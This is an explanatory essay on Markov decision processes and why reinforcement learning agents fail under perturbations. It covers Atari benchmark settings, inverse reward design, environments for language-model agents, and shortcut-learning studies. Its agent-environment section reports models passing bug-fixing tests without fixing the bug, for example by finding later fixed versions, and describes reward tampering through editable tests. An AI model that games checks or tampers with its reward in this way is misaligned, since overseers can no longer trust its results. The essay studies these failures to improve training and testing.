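# Markov decision processes in reinforcement learning and the need to anticipate perturbations

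## What a Markov decision process is and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and to control the plasma in fusion experiments. Before any learning starts, the designer, a researcher or engineer, has to specify which situations can arise, what the agent can do in them, what happens next, and which results count as good. Designers usually do this with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. They also decide how to train and test the agent. Trained agents often have to work in conditions that differ from those their designers described, which raises the question of how much a designer must foresee.

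Richard Bellman and others developed the Markov decision process in operations research in the 1950s. Ronald Howard invented policy iteration, a standard way of solving it, to improve the mailing of Sears catalogues. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted the model for problems in which the agent does not know the probabilities and has to learn from experience.

### The parts of the model

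A delivery robot that makes a single choice, between a bridge and a road, is enough to show what each part does.

- The states, S, are the situations the agent can be in. The robot starts at a fork and ends up across the bridge, fallen from it, or at the end of the road.
- The actions, A, are the things the agent can do. At the fork the robot can take the bridge or the road.
- The transition function, P, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. On the bridge the robot crosses with probability p = 0.95 and falls with probability 0.05. On the road it always arrives.
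- The reward function, R, gives the number the agent receives. Crossing the bridge pays +10, falling pays −10, and the road pays 6.
- The starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. The robot always starts at the fork.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it reduces the weight of a reward for every step the agent must wait for it. With only one choice to make, the robot never waits, so γ has no effect here.

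Definitions of the tuple vary slightly. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, leaves out the discount factor γ because in practice people tune it to suit the solution method. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) includes it and treats it, together with the reward function, as representing the designer's preferences. On that view, choosing γ is part of specifying the task, because it sets how much the distant future matters.

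"Markov" means that once the present state and action are fixed, the earlier history makes no further difference to the next state or the reward. Whether this holds depends on how the states are defined. If the bridge weakened slightly with every crossing, "at the fork" would leave out relevant information, and the state would have to include a count of past crossings. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a designer can always satisfy the restriction by making the entire history the state, though the result may be too large to use. In principle, a designer can handle changes in the environment the same way, provided the state can represent them.

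A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Always take the bridge" is a policy. The value of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average from a given starting state s:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\,\big]$$

Here R_1 is the reward for the first step, R_2 the reward for the second, and so on without end. E is the average over everything that can happen when the agent starts in s and follows π. Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than stopping. The effective length of the problem is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 when γ = 0.99. Rewards far beyond that length hardly count. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) object in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot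 of Machine Learning* that disasters so far ahead hardly count either.

Many problems come in episodes instead. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the starting distribution and runs for at most a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The value is usually the plain sum of the episode's rewards. The robot's episodes have a horizon of one, a case also called a contextual bandit. After each episode, even one that ends in a fall, the training program puts the robot back at the fork in its original condition. Real robots do not recover from falls so easily, and even a successful trip causes some wear on their motors.

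The bridge is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, or 9 when p = 0.95. The road is worth 6, so a robot that tries both often enough will learn to take the bridge.

### Three assumptions that people run together

At least three of the MDP's assumptions have different origins, and a designer can drop one while keeping the others, though critics and defenders of the MDP often treat its assumptions as a group.

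One assumption is that the designer can write down all the parts. Classical planning requires this because the planner computes the best policy from the transition probabilities. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) says that in many cases it is debatable whether the decision maker knows those probabilities. Reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement for the agent, because the robot can learn by trying the bridge a few thousand times without being told that p is 0.95. But unless the robot practises on the actual bridge, it practises in a simulator, and somebody has to put either the number 0.95 or the physics that produces it into that simulator. In both cases, the designer still has to write the reward function.

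Another assumption is stationarity, which means that the transition and reward functions do not change over time. The state can change at every step, but the probability of each change stays the same, so the bridge holds with probability 0.95 on both the first delivery and the ten-thousandth. Stationarity is part of the standard definition, and Balloch lists it beside the Markov property and the assumption that the agent can see the whole state. However, *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a property that an MDP may have or lack, and Gazi and colleagues assume it unless they note otherwise. A stationary discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and does not change over time, so an agent that has found such a policy has no reason to go on learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi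 (2026), in *Position*, attribute the field's habit of training a policy, freezing it and releasing it, which they call "train-then-fix", partly to this result.

The remaining assumption, which is not part of the tuple, is that the agent is tested in the same environment it was trained in. An MDP describes one environment, so a designer who expects the test environment to differ can define a second MDP. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (2022) defines a training MDP and a testing MDP that share their states, actions, rewards and horizon but have different transition functions. The agent can draw samples only from the training MDP. Both MDPs can be stationary. For example, a bridge that is icy for the robot's entire deployment satisfies the stationarity assumption, even though it differs from the bridge in the simulator.

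Researchers habitually test reinforcement learning agents in the same environments they trained them in. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described this practice as customary in the most common benchmarks of the time. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, still called it typical, and added that it allows an agent to memorise behaviour that earns high reward without learning the behaviour its designer wanted.

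Lehman and colleagues, however, treat it as a simplifying assumption of MDPs themselves that the deployment environment is the same as the training environment and will remain so. This is too strong as a reading of the definition, as the pair of MDPs above shows, but it is more convincing as an account of how the definition steers research. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) explains how this happens. It lists the MDP formalism and the practice of training a finished policy and then testing it as separate commitments that reinforce each other. Anyone who wants a finished policy will look for a formalism in which an optimal one exists, and benchmarks with an obvious optimal policy will favour algorithms that deliver one. The distinction between formalism and practice matters to designers because they can test in a second environment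 without changing the mathematics, whereas giving up stationarity means giving up the guarantee that a fixed optimal policy exists.

### Why the habit was reasonable

In planning, the model defines the problem. Someone who computes the best mailing list for a given set of response probabilities has no separate environment in which to test it. If the probabilities are wrong, the fault lies in the data used to produce them, and testing the policy against the same probabilities would not reveal it.

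Games are even better suited to training a policy and then fixing it, because a program that implements the rules of backgammon reproduces the game exactly. TD-Gammon, an early success of the field, learned by playing against itself and competed with its policy frozen. Researchers had solved checkers by 2007, and further learning could not improve the resulting program's win rate. Behdin and colleagues want deployed agents to keep learning, but they concede that train-then-fix suited the celebrated successes, because the environments were stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or the deployment was too brief or too local for much drift to appear.

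Gazi and colleagues make a similar point about the agent that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and raced it as a fixed controller. The cars, controls and physics stayed the same between races, but the opponents changed. The developers anticipated this and trained the agent against a varied population of opponents instead of using pure self-play, which would have been simpler. When developers of game-playing programs have not anticipated such differences, people have sometimes found the resulting weaknesses. Balloch describes an open-source Go program that lost 14 of 15 games to one unfamiliar strategy.

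### Perturbations, and why training does not reveal them

A perturbation is any difference between the training environment and the deployment environment, which is where the trained policy is used. The difference can be in the states, observations, actions, rewards, transitions or starting conditions.

Published definitions tend to be narrower. *AndroidReality* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, defines a perturbation as a map from the original MDP to an altered one, in which the states, actions and transitions may differ but the reward stays the same. Its examples include unexpected screens and delayed responses. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) lets the rewards change along with the transitions, and tests simulated robots with an obstacle in the way, a force on one joint or failed motors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying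 Environments* (2020) also lets both change but keeps the states and actions fixed. Balloch's "novelty" is a sudden change that nobody could have anticipated, which excludes slow wear and any change a designer foresaw. These restrictions are sensible for each work's purposes, but they are also guesses about what will stay the same. For example, a robot prepared only for changes in transitions is not prepared for a change in reward, such as when customers start to care about something other than speed.

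Suppose the bridge is icy at deployment and p falls to 0.7. The bridge is then worth 20 × 0.7 − 10, or 4, and the road, still worth 6, is the better choice. The two are equal at p = 0.8. A robot that learned on the dry bridge and then stopped learning will keep taking the bridge, and will average 2 less per delivery than it would on the road. Some perturbations don't change the best choice. A light frost that lowered p to 0.85 would leave the bridge worth 7, which is still more than the road.

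Training could not have prepared the robot for the ice, because a learning algorithm changes a policy in response to the rewards that policy earns, and all of those rewards come from the environment the designer supplied. With a camera, the robot could follow the policy "always take the bridge" or the policy "take the bridge unless its surface is white". On a bridge that is never white, both earn 9, so training does not favour either, although on the icy bridge the cautious policy would earn 6 and the other 4. If using the camera reduces the reward even slightly, say by 0.1 for battery power, the cautious policy earns 8.9 in training and the algorithm will discard it. Lehman and colleagues warn of this stronger effect, in which hard optimisation against a closed model of the world makes an agent more brittle outside that model than it would otherwise have been.

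An MDP accounts for uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are specified. The transition function already includes the 5 per cent chance of a fall on the dry bridge, and the robot weighs it correctly, but the ice changes that probability. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Some formalisms allow for it. Bounded-parameter MDPs, for instance, accept a range for each probability instead of a single number. Lehman and colleagues object that nearly all such extensions still require a researcher to "quantitatively anticipate important properties about qualitatively unknown future risk". The bridge example supports their objection, because a designer who writes that p lies between 0.9 and 1 has still left out the ice, as has one who writes 0.95.

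Milton Friedman did not accept Knight's distinction. He held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On that view, the designer should simply assign a probability to ice. That is good advice for ice, which anyone who builds delivery robots for a cold town can anticipate, but it is less helpful for a change the designer hasn't thought of.

A better hope is that the agent will generalise, or behave sensibly in conditions it never met, as large neural networks sometimes do. The robot with the camera might slow down and turn back when it sees a white surface. But its training rewards did not select for that response, so the designer has no reason to count on it without a test. Somebody still has to think of ice to include it in the test.

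## Specifying the states, actions, rewards and transitions

Whether the delivery robot can respond to ice depends partly on choices its designer made before training. Without a camera, the robot receives the same input at an icy bridge as at a dry one. With a camera but only two actions, taking the bridge and taking the road, it can avoid the ice but cannot slow down or turn back halfway. Designers have good reason to leave such things out, because a smaller problem is quicker to learn, but they are also predicting that what they omit will not matter later.

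Atari video games show that many of these choices remain even when other people built the environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a program of the same name (ALE) that connects learning agents to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The benchmark has around 60 games, whose rules and scoring were designed by professionals to entertain people, without reinforcement learning in mind. One obvious way to define the MDP is to treat the screens as states, the joystick positions as actions and the emulator as the transition function.

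Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls this mapping natural but naive. Agents interact with the emulator through the ALE and usually another software library, and both have settings that change the process the agent experiences. To measure the effect of several settings, Castro trained DQN five times under each. DQN is the agent Mnih and colleagues used in 2015 to reach superhuman scores at arcade games. Castro is concerned with whether algorithms that do well on Atari will do well elsewhere, but the settings also determine which changes in a game an agent could detect or respond to.

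### What the agent sees

The console draws 60 frames a second, and most agents use frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for four frames. The agent then receives a single picture made from the last two frames, taking the brighter value of each pixel. With frame stacking, the agent's input is the four most recent of these pictures. The common libraries also shrink each picture to 84 by 84 pixels and by default remove the colour.

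Repeating each action lets the agent play through more of the game for each decision it computes. Combining two frames keeps objects visible in games that draw them only on alternate frames. Stacking frames lets the agent tell how objects are moving, since a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

Castro found that changing the number of frames skipped or stacked greatly changed DQN's scores. He takes this as evidence that a screen is not a state, because earlier screens would not help so much if the present one held everything relevant. He therefore prefers to call each screen an observation and to treat the game as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent must infer a state it cannot see. For these games, the true state is in the console's memory.

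Mnih and colleagues formally dealt with this by defining the state as the entire sequence of screens and actions, the remedy that Gazi and colleagues describe, but their agent received only four pictures. These were spaced four frames apart and covered about a quarter of a second, so the policy had no access to earlier events that left no mark on the screen. If somebody altered a game so that a door opened ten seconds after the player picked up a key, the agent would have nothing in its input to help it time its arrival. If the alteration instead marked dangerous objects with a new colour of the same brightness as the old one, the agent's pictures would not change. Both cases are plausible, since researchers do modify Atari games to test trained agents. More training would not help in either case unless the designer first changed the input.

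### What the agent can do

The Atari joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which makes 18 possible actions. In many games, several actions have the same effect. In Phoenix, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left produces the same move, and the ALE can reduce the 18 actions to 8. The experiments in *The Arcade Learning Environment* did not use these reduced sets, but most libraries now use them by default.

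A reduced action set is attractive because it gives the agent less to try out. Castro's runs show that the choice of set can have a large effect on DQN's scores, so part of an agent's performance may come from someone's knowledge of which moves matter. That knowledge holds only for the current version of the game. In Phoenix, for example, upward moves have no function of their own. If a revised version gave them one, an agent with the reduced set could not learn to use it, however long it trained, because it could not make those moves even by accident.

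Pong and Breakout lost more in the conversion. People originally played them with a paddle, a controller whose position varies continuously, and the ALE replaces it with a choice of left, right or neither. Castro points out that this can make the games harder or easier than their makers intended. It may also limit how well an agent could respond to a faster ball, since the agent moves in fixed steps, while a player with the original controller can cover the distance in one quick turn. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) adds continuous joystick control to the same emulator, so researchers can compare the two kinds of action directly, but it does not yet include the paddles.

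### Where an episode begins and ends

The emulator is deterministic and starts each game in the same state, so an agent could do well by memorising a series of moves and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Mnih and colleagues began each episode with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and most libraries have kept that limit.

This adds little variety. A given number of idle moves always leads to the same position, so each game has at most 31 starting positions, all within the first two seconds of play. No episode starts halfway through a level or with an enemy in an unusual place. Machado and colleagues later introduced "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. The current ALE does this with probability 0.25 by default. Sticky actions make the transitions themselves random and prepare the agent for delayed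 controls, but not for changes in how enemies move.

Researchers have disagreed more about when an episode should end. Many Atari games give the player several lives. In training, DQN's episodes ended as soon as the agent lost one, but in testing it played until the game was over. This choice affects what DQN learns, because after each action it adjusts its estimate of that action's value towards a target. If the episode continues, the target is the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the episode has ended, the target is the reward alone. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that loses a life and scores nothing, but could expect 50 more points from its remaining lives. With γ = 0.99, the target is 49.5 if the episode continues and 0 if losing a life ends it.

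*Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that ending an episode when the agent loses a life makes the agent risk averse. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without this rule on Breakout and Seaquest, and defends it. It argues that human players know from their first game that losing a life is bad, and that it is hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) instead recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, because researchers should put as little knowledge of particular games into the training as possible. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that the life-loss rule improves scores in some simpler games, and cites earlier work in which it lowered scores in others because the agent could not learn what happens after it loses a life.

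The defence is reasonable for the games as published, but it depends on the designer anticipating how they might change. If someone altered a game so that losing a life returned the player to a safer place with the score intact, an agent trained under the rule would have learned to treat that useful move as the end of the episode.

Castro found that this setting, too, can have a large effect on DQN's scores. By default, a lost life ends the episode in CleanRL and StableBaselines3 but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium. Two researchers who train the same algorithm on the same game with their library's default may therefore be working on different MDPs without knowing it. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a milder variant, in which agents receive an end signal when they lose a life but the game continues, and concluded that these agents' results are not comparable with those of agents that receive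 no such signal.

The designer also has to decide how long an episode may last. Without a limit, an agent playing Tennis could refuse to serve and so never lose a point. The ALE's default limit is 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play.

### What earns reward

In the ALE, the reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score. The scale of scores varies greatly between games, so Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This let them use the same learning rate and other training settings for every game.

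After clipping, an agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. If it has time to collect either two objects worth 1 point each or one object worth 1,000, clipped rewards favour the two small ones. If a new version of the game raised an object's value from 10 points to 500, the clipped reward would still be 1, so the agent could not detect the change and further training would give it no reason to behave differently.

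Researchers nevertheless report the raw score, without clipping or discounting. Castro observes that most agents are optimising something different. He allows that the mismatch may be useful as a kind of test, but asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and for evaluation. Atari agents are therefore tested only roughly where they were trained, because the test may count rewards differently and let the agent play on after losing a life. Clipping is also avoidable. *Observe and Look Further* describes an agent that learned from raw rewards with a discount factor of 0.999, which gave it an effective length of 1,000 steps instead of 100. It needed an additional term in the learning rule to keep training stable at that discount factor.

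Atari games come with a score, but for most tasks the designer must invent the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, question the underlying assumption that the designer can assign a number to each state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The two can agree throughout training and differ afterwards.

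### Reward as evidence of what the designer wants

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should expect the reward function to diverge from what its designer wants. The designer makes sure that the function produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations. The function still returns a number in situations she never considered, but that number may be no evidence of what she wants.

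In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects grass and dirt, trains a classifier to recognise them, and writes a reward that depends on its output. The robot later comes to lava. The classifier was not trained on lava, so it returns a meaningless label, which the reward function converts into an arbitrary number. The robot may then drive into the lava, which Alice did not want but had written nothing to discourage.

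Inverse reward design means working backwards from the reward Alice wrote, called the proxy, to the rewards she might have meant. The method describes a route by its features, such as the number of grass, dirt and lava squares it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward for a route is the sum of each feature times its weight. Write w̃ for Alice's proxy weights, w* for the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ for the training environment without its rewards. The central assumption is that Alice was more likely to choose a proxy the better its results in training were by her true standard:

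$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the routes the robot takes in M̃ when it follows the proxy, so w*ᵀφ̃ is what those routes are worth to Alice on average. β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she chooses a proxy at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one. Bayes' rule combines the formula with a prior, which is the probability of each possible w* before anyone has seen the proxy, to give the probability of each w* given the proxy she wrote.

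The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy Alice writes, and a lava weight of −100 gives the same total reward as one of +100. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy leaves the robot's beliefs about the lava weight unchanged. Its beliefs about the grass weight do change, because different proxies would have sent it over different amounts of grass.

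If the robot acts on these beliefs by maximising average value, it may still drive through lava. Suppose the direct route to the target crosses one square of lava and is worth 8 apart from that square, while a detour over dirt is worth 7. The robot considers lava weights of −5, 0 and +5 equally likely. The direct route is then worth 3, 8 or 13, which averages 8, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible weights and choose the route whose lowest value across the sample is highest. The direct route's lowest value is 3, while the detour is worth 7 whatever the lava weight, so the robot takes the detour.

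"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on grid maps by counting the runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading that identified lava directly, though the proxy put no meaningful weight on it. In a harder version, it had only 50 numerical readings for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples each of grass, dirt and target. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. When the proxy depended on the output of a terrain classifier, as Alice's did, every method did worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

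The method also handled a case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task. Two sets of sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training but differed on lava, which one set registered as grass and the other as the target. The proxy reward relied on one set, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. Because the robot planned for the worst case under either reward, it went to a target that both sets identified.

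This works even if Alice never thinks of lava, which reduces what she must foresee. She does need sensors and features that distinguish lava from dirt. If the robot's readings were the same for both, it would treat lava as dirt and drive into it. The robot also needs a description of the training environment and must compute how it would have behaved there under many other rewards, which takes a lot of computation when the environment is complicated. The prior must assign some probability to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this can easily fail with their linear rewards, for example if the features are the red, green and blue values of each square. They also assume that Alice's mistakes follow a simple random pattern, whereas real designers may repeat the same mistake.

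Caution also has a drawback, because the calculation that keeps the robot out of lava would also keep it away from a pot of gold if the training maps had contained none. The worst case also depends on a reference point, since adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which route looks safest. In their comparison, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference. They suspect this was because a route much like the training ones was usually still available. A robot whose surroundings had changed completely would have no such route.

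Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be key to using the method well. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the linear proxy but no longer requires the true reward to be linear, as long as the robot can start from a prior and estimate how the evidence changes that prior.

### The same choices for language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write code, search documents and operate websites. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts this with the earlier practice of training models on human preferences, which amounts to an MDP with one step, like the robot's choice at the fork. The prompt is the only state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends when the response is scored. An agent that uses tools acts many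 times, and its actions affect what it reads next, so the paper models its task as a POMDP.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such training environments, for a post in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026. One of their examples is a task in which the model must fix a bug in a software project. The parts of the process are then roughly these:

| Part | In a bug-fixing task |
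|---|---|
| State | Every file and running program in the sandbox, a closed-off software container |
| Observation | The context: the prompt, the tool calls so far and their outputs |
| Actions | Written text and tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command |
| Transitions | Whatever the operating system and tools in the sandbox do in response |
| Reward | The result of an automatic checker that runs the project's tests |
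| Starting distribution | A collection of tasks, each with a project at a particular point in its history |

Researchers distinguish state from observation in different ways. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software-engineering agents, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) define the state as the full context, so the agent sees the whole state by definition. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats the model's input as only the visible part of a larger state. The second definition is more useful to a designer who is worried about change. If a colleague edits a file after the agent has read it, the context still holds the old version, and a model that defines the state as the context cannot represent the difference. Memory limits add to the problem, as they do in Atari. The agent in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) can access only a bounded window of its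 own history.

The designer determines the available actions by choosing the model's tools. A model that has no way to ask the user questions cannot clarify an ambiguous instruction, just as the Phoenix player cannot move up. Zhang and colleagues divide actions into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which query tools or change the environment. This division works in a sandbox without people, but after release a user may read the text and act on it, so text can change the environment too.

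The reward is often a single number given at the end. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, the basic reward is 1 if the final result passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. Such a check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it has the same weakness as Alice's reward, because tests reflect what the programmers wanted only in the cases the tests cover. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better engineering trade-offs, and a reward that depends only on passing does not favour those. Models also find ways to pass without solving the problem. In some environments, they could look up later versions of the project where the bug was already fixed. The interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

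Everitt and colleagues separate such tricks from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. An MDP normally assumes that the agent cannot change the reward function. If a designer stores the tests where the agent can edit them, the reward function is part of the environment, even if the formal MDP places it outside. After release there may be no reward at all. In *PABU* (2026), a deployed agent has access to neither the true state nor the reward signal, so a change that ruined its results would not show up as a lower score.

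Developers choose the starting tasks partly by difficulty. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it in about 70 per cent of attempts. These rules are sensible for learning quickly, but they are based on the current model's success rate, not on how often users will need a task or what could go wrong during it.

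The easiest way to specify transitions is to assume that tools always work. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a case this leaves out, in which a command to turn off the lights works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing because of a slow network or a system error. If the failures were independent, an agent that sent ten such commands without checking the results would succeed with all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. An agent trained in a sandbox where every command worked would have had no reason to learn to check.

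A more faithful environment costs more. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. A researcher at one laboratory complained that many replicas are too buggy to be useful. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the tools instead of building them. The designer no longer has to specify how each tool behaves, but the agent learns to use the tools as the model simulates them, including any errors in the simulation.

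Designers also assume that a sandbox has no effect on anything outside it. In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had believed to be isolated were connected to real systems, so their agents' actions had consequences that the specified transitions did not include.

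## What testing in the training environment fails to show

An agent's score in its training environment shows how well its policy works there, but not which features of the environment the policy depends on. On a dry bridge, the robot that always crosses gets the same reward as the one that avoids white surfaces. A tester has to change the environment to find out which kind of policy an agent has learned.

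### The paddle and the coin

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent that follows the paddle can score about as well as one that follows the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, changed the game so that the two policies would score differently. The source code is proprietary, so they altered values in the console's memory while the game ran. In their "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle stops after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball back. Agents trained in ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, won that game by an average of 16 points but lost the lazy-enemy version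 by 12.6. PPO can learn to win the new version, since agents trained in it from the start won by 18.1.

Inspecting the trained agent would not have revealed the problem. An importance map marks the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choice. For Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which is what a designer would expect to see if the agent were following the ball.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, describes a similar shortcut in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Because the agents were still good at dodging enemies, Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation rather than a failure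 of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Training on many levels did not prevent this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, describes an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the end. On test levels with the coin elsewhere, it got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any tendency to look for coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by working out how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents got the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them, though not much.

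### Simpler versions of 17 games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts across 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. By then the HackAtari collection had grown from 50 variations to more than 224. The researchers mainly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty.

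Blüml and colleagues tested six deep learning algorithms, most of them published between 2015 and 2020, along with several agents that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels. The six included DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. All the deep agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. Each agent played 30 episodes per setting, with at least three random seeds. The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and its table of scores lists 32.

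Because raw scores are not comparable between games, the study compares each agent with its own earlier performance:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

M is the agent's score in the original game and M′ is its score in the variation, while R and R′ are the corresponding scores of an agent that presses buttons at random. A change of 0 means the agent did as well as before, and −1 means it did no better than random play. DQN scored 19 in ordinary Pong and −15 against the lazy enemy. If random play scores about −20 in both, DQN's change is (5 − 39)/39, or −0.87.

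The raw scores vary a good deal between games and between agents:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
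| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN could do this when the cars were moving but not at all when they stood still, although that should make crossing trivial.

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in its description of the method and 134 in its results section. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on that game and 15 minutes on one variation. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises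 the reward for robbing a bank. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, possibly because they were tired or had memorised a safe route through the old maze.

IMPALA, among the best of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the same 15 games. (Its raw score more than halved in nine, so the tenth presumably depends on subtracting the score from random play.) The other deep agents generally lost more. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons.

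The 15 variations are not a fair sample of possible changes, because the researchers selected ones on which most agents did worse. People also had an advantage, since they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies could not change. People often played the original games poorly, too. In a smaller test by Delfosse and colleagues, with at least three people per game, people lost ordinary Pong by 13.7 points and the lazy-enemy version by 12.2, while the PPO agents lost the lazy-enemy version by 12.6. By the study's measure, the people adapted and the agents' performance collapsed, although both lost the lazy-enemy version by about the same margin.

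Some of the lower scores can be explained without shortcuts. In Seaquest, agents earn points by shooting enemies, so when one variation removed the enemies, IMPALA's score fell from 951 to 0. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but the agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys, and without monkeys they scored almost nothing. They had maximized the score, as they were trained to do, but the observed reward differed from what a person would take to be the aim of the game.

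The evidence for shortcuts is stronger when neither the rules nor the sources of points change. Making a boxer red doesn't change how it fights, but it took all six deep agents from winning easily to narrowly losing. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, which people often fail to notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314.

### Agents that lost less

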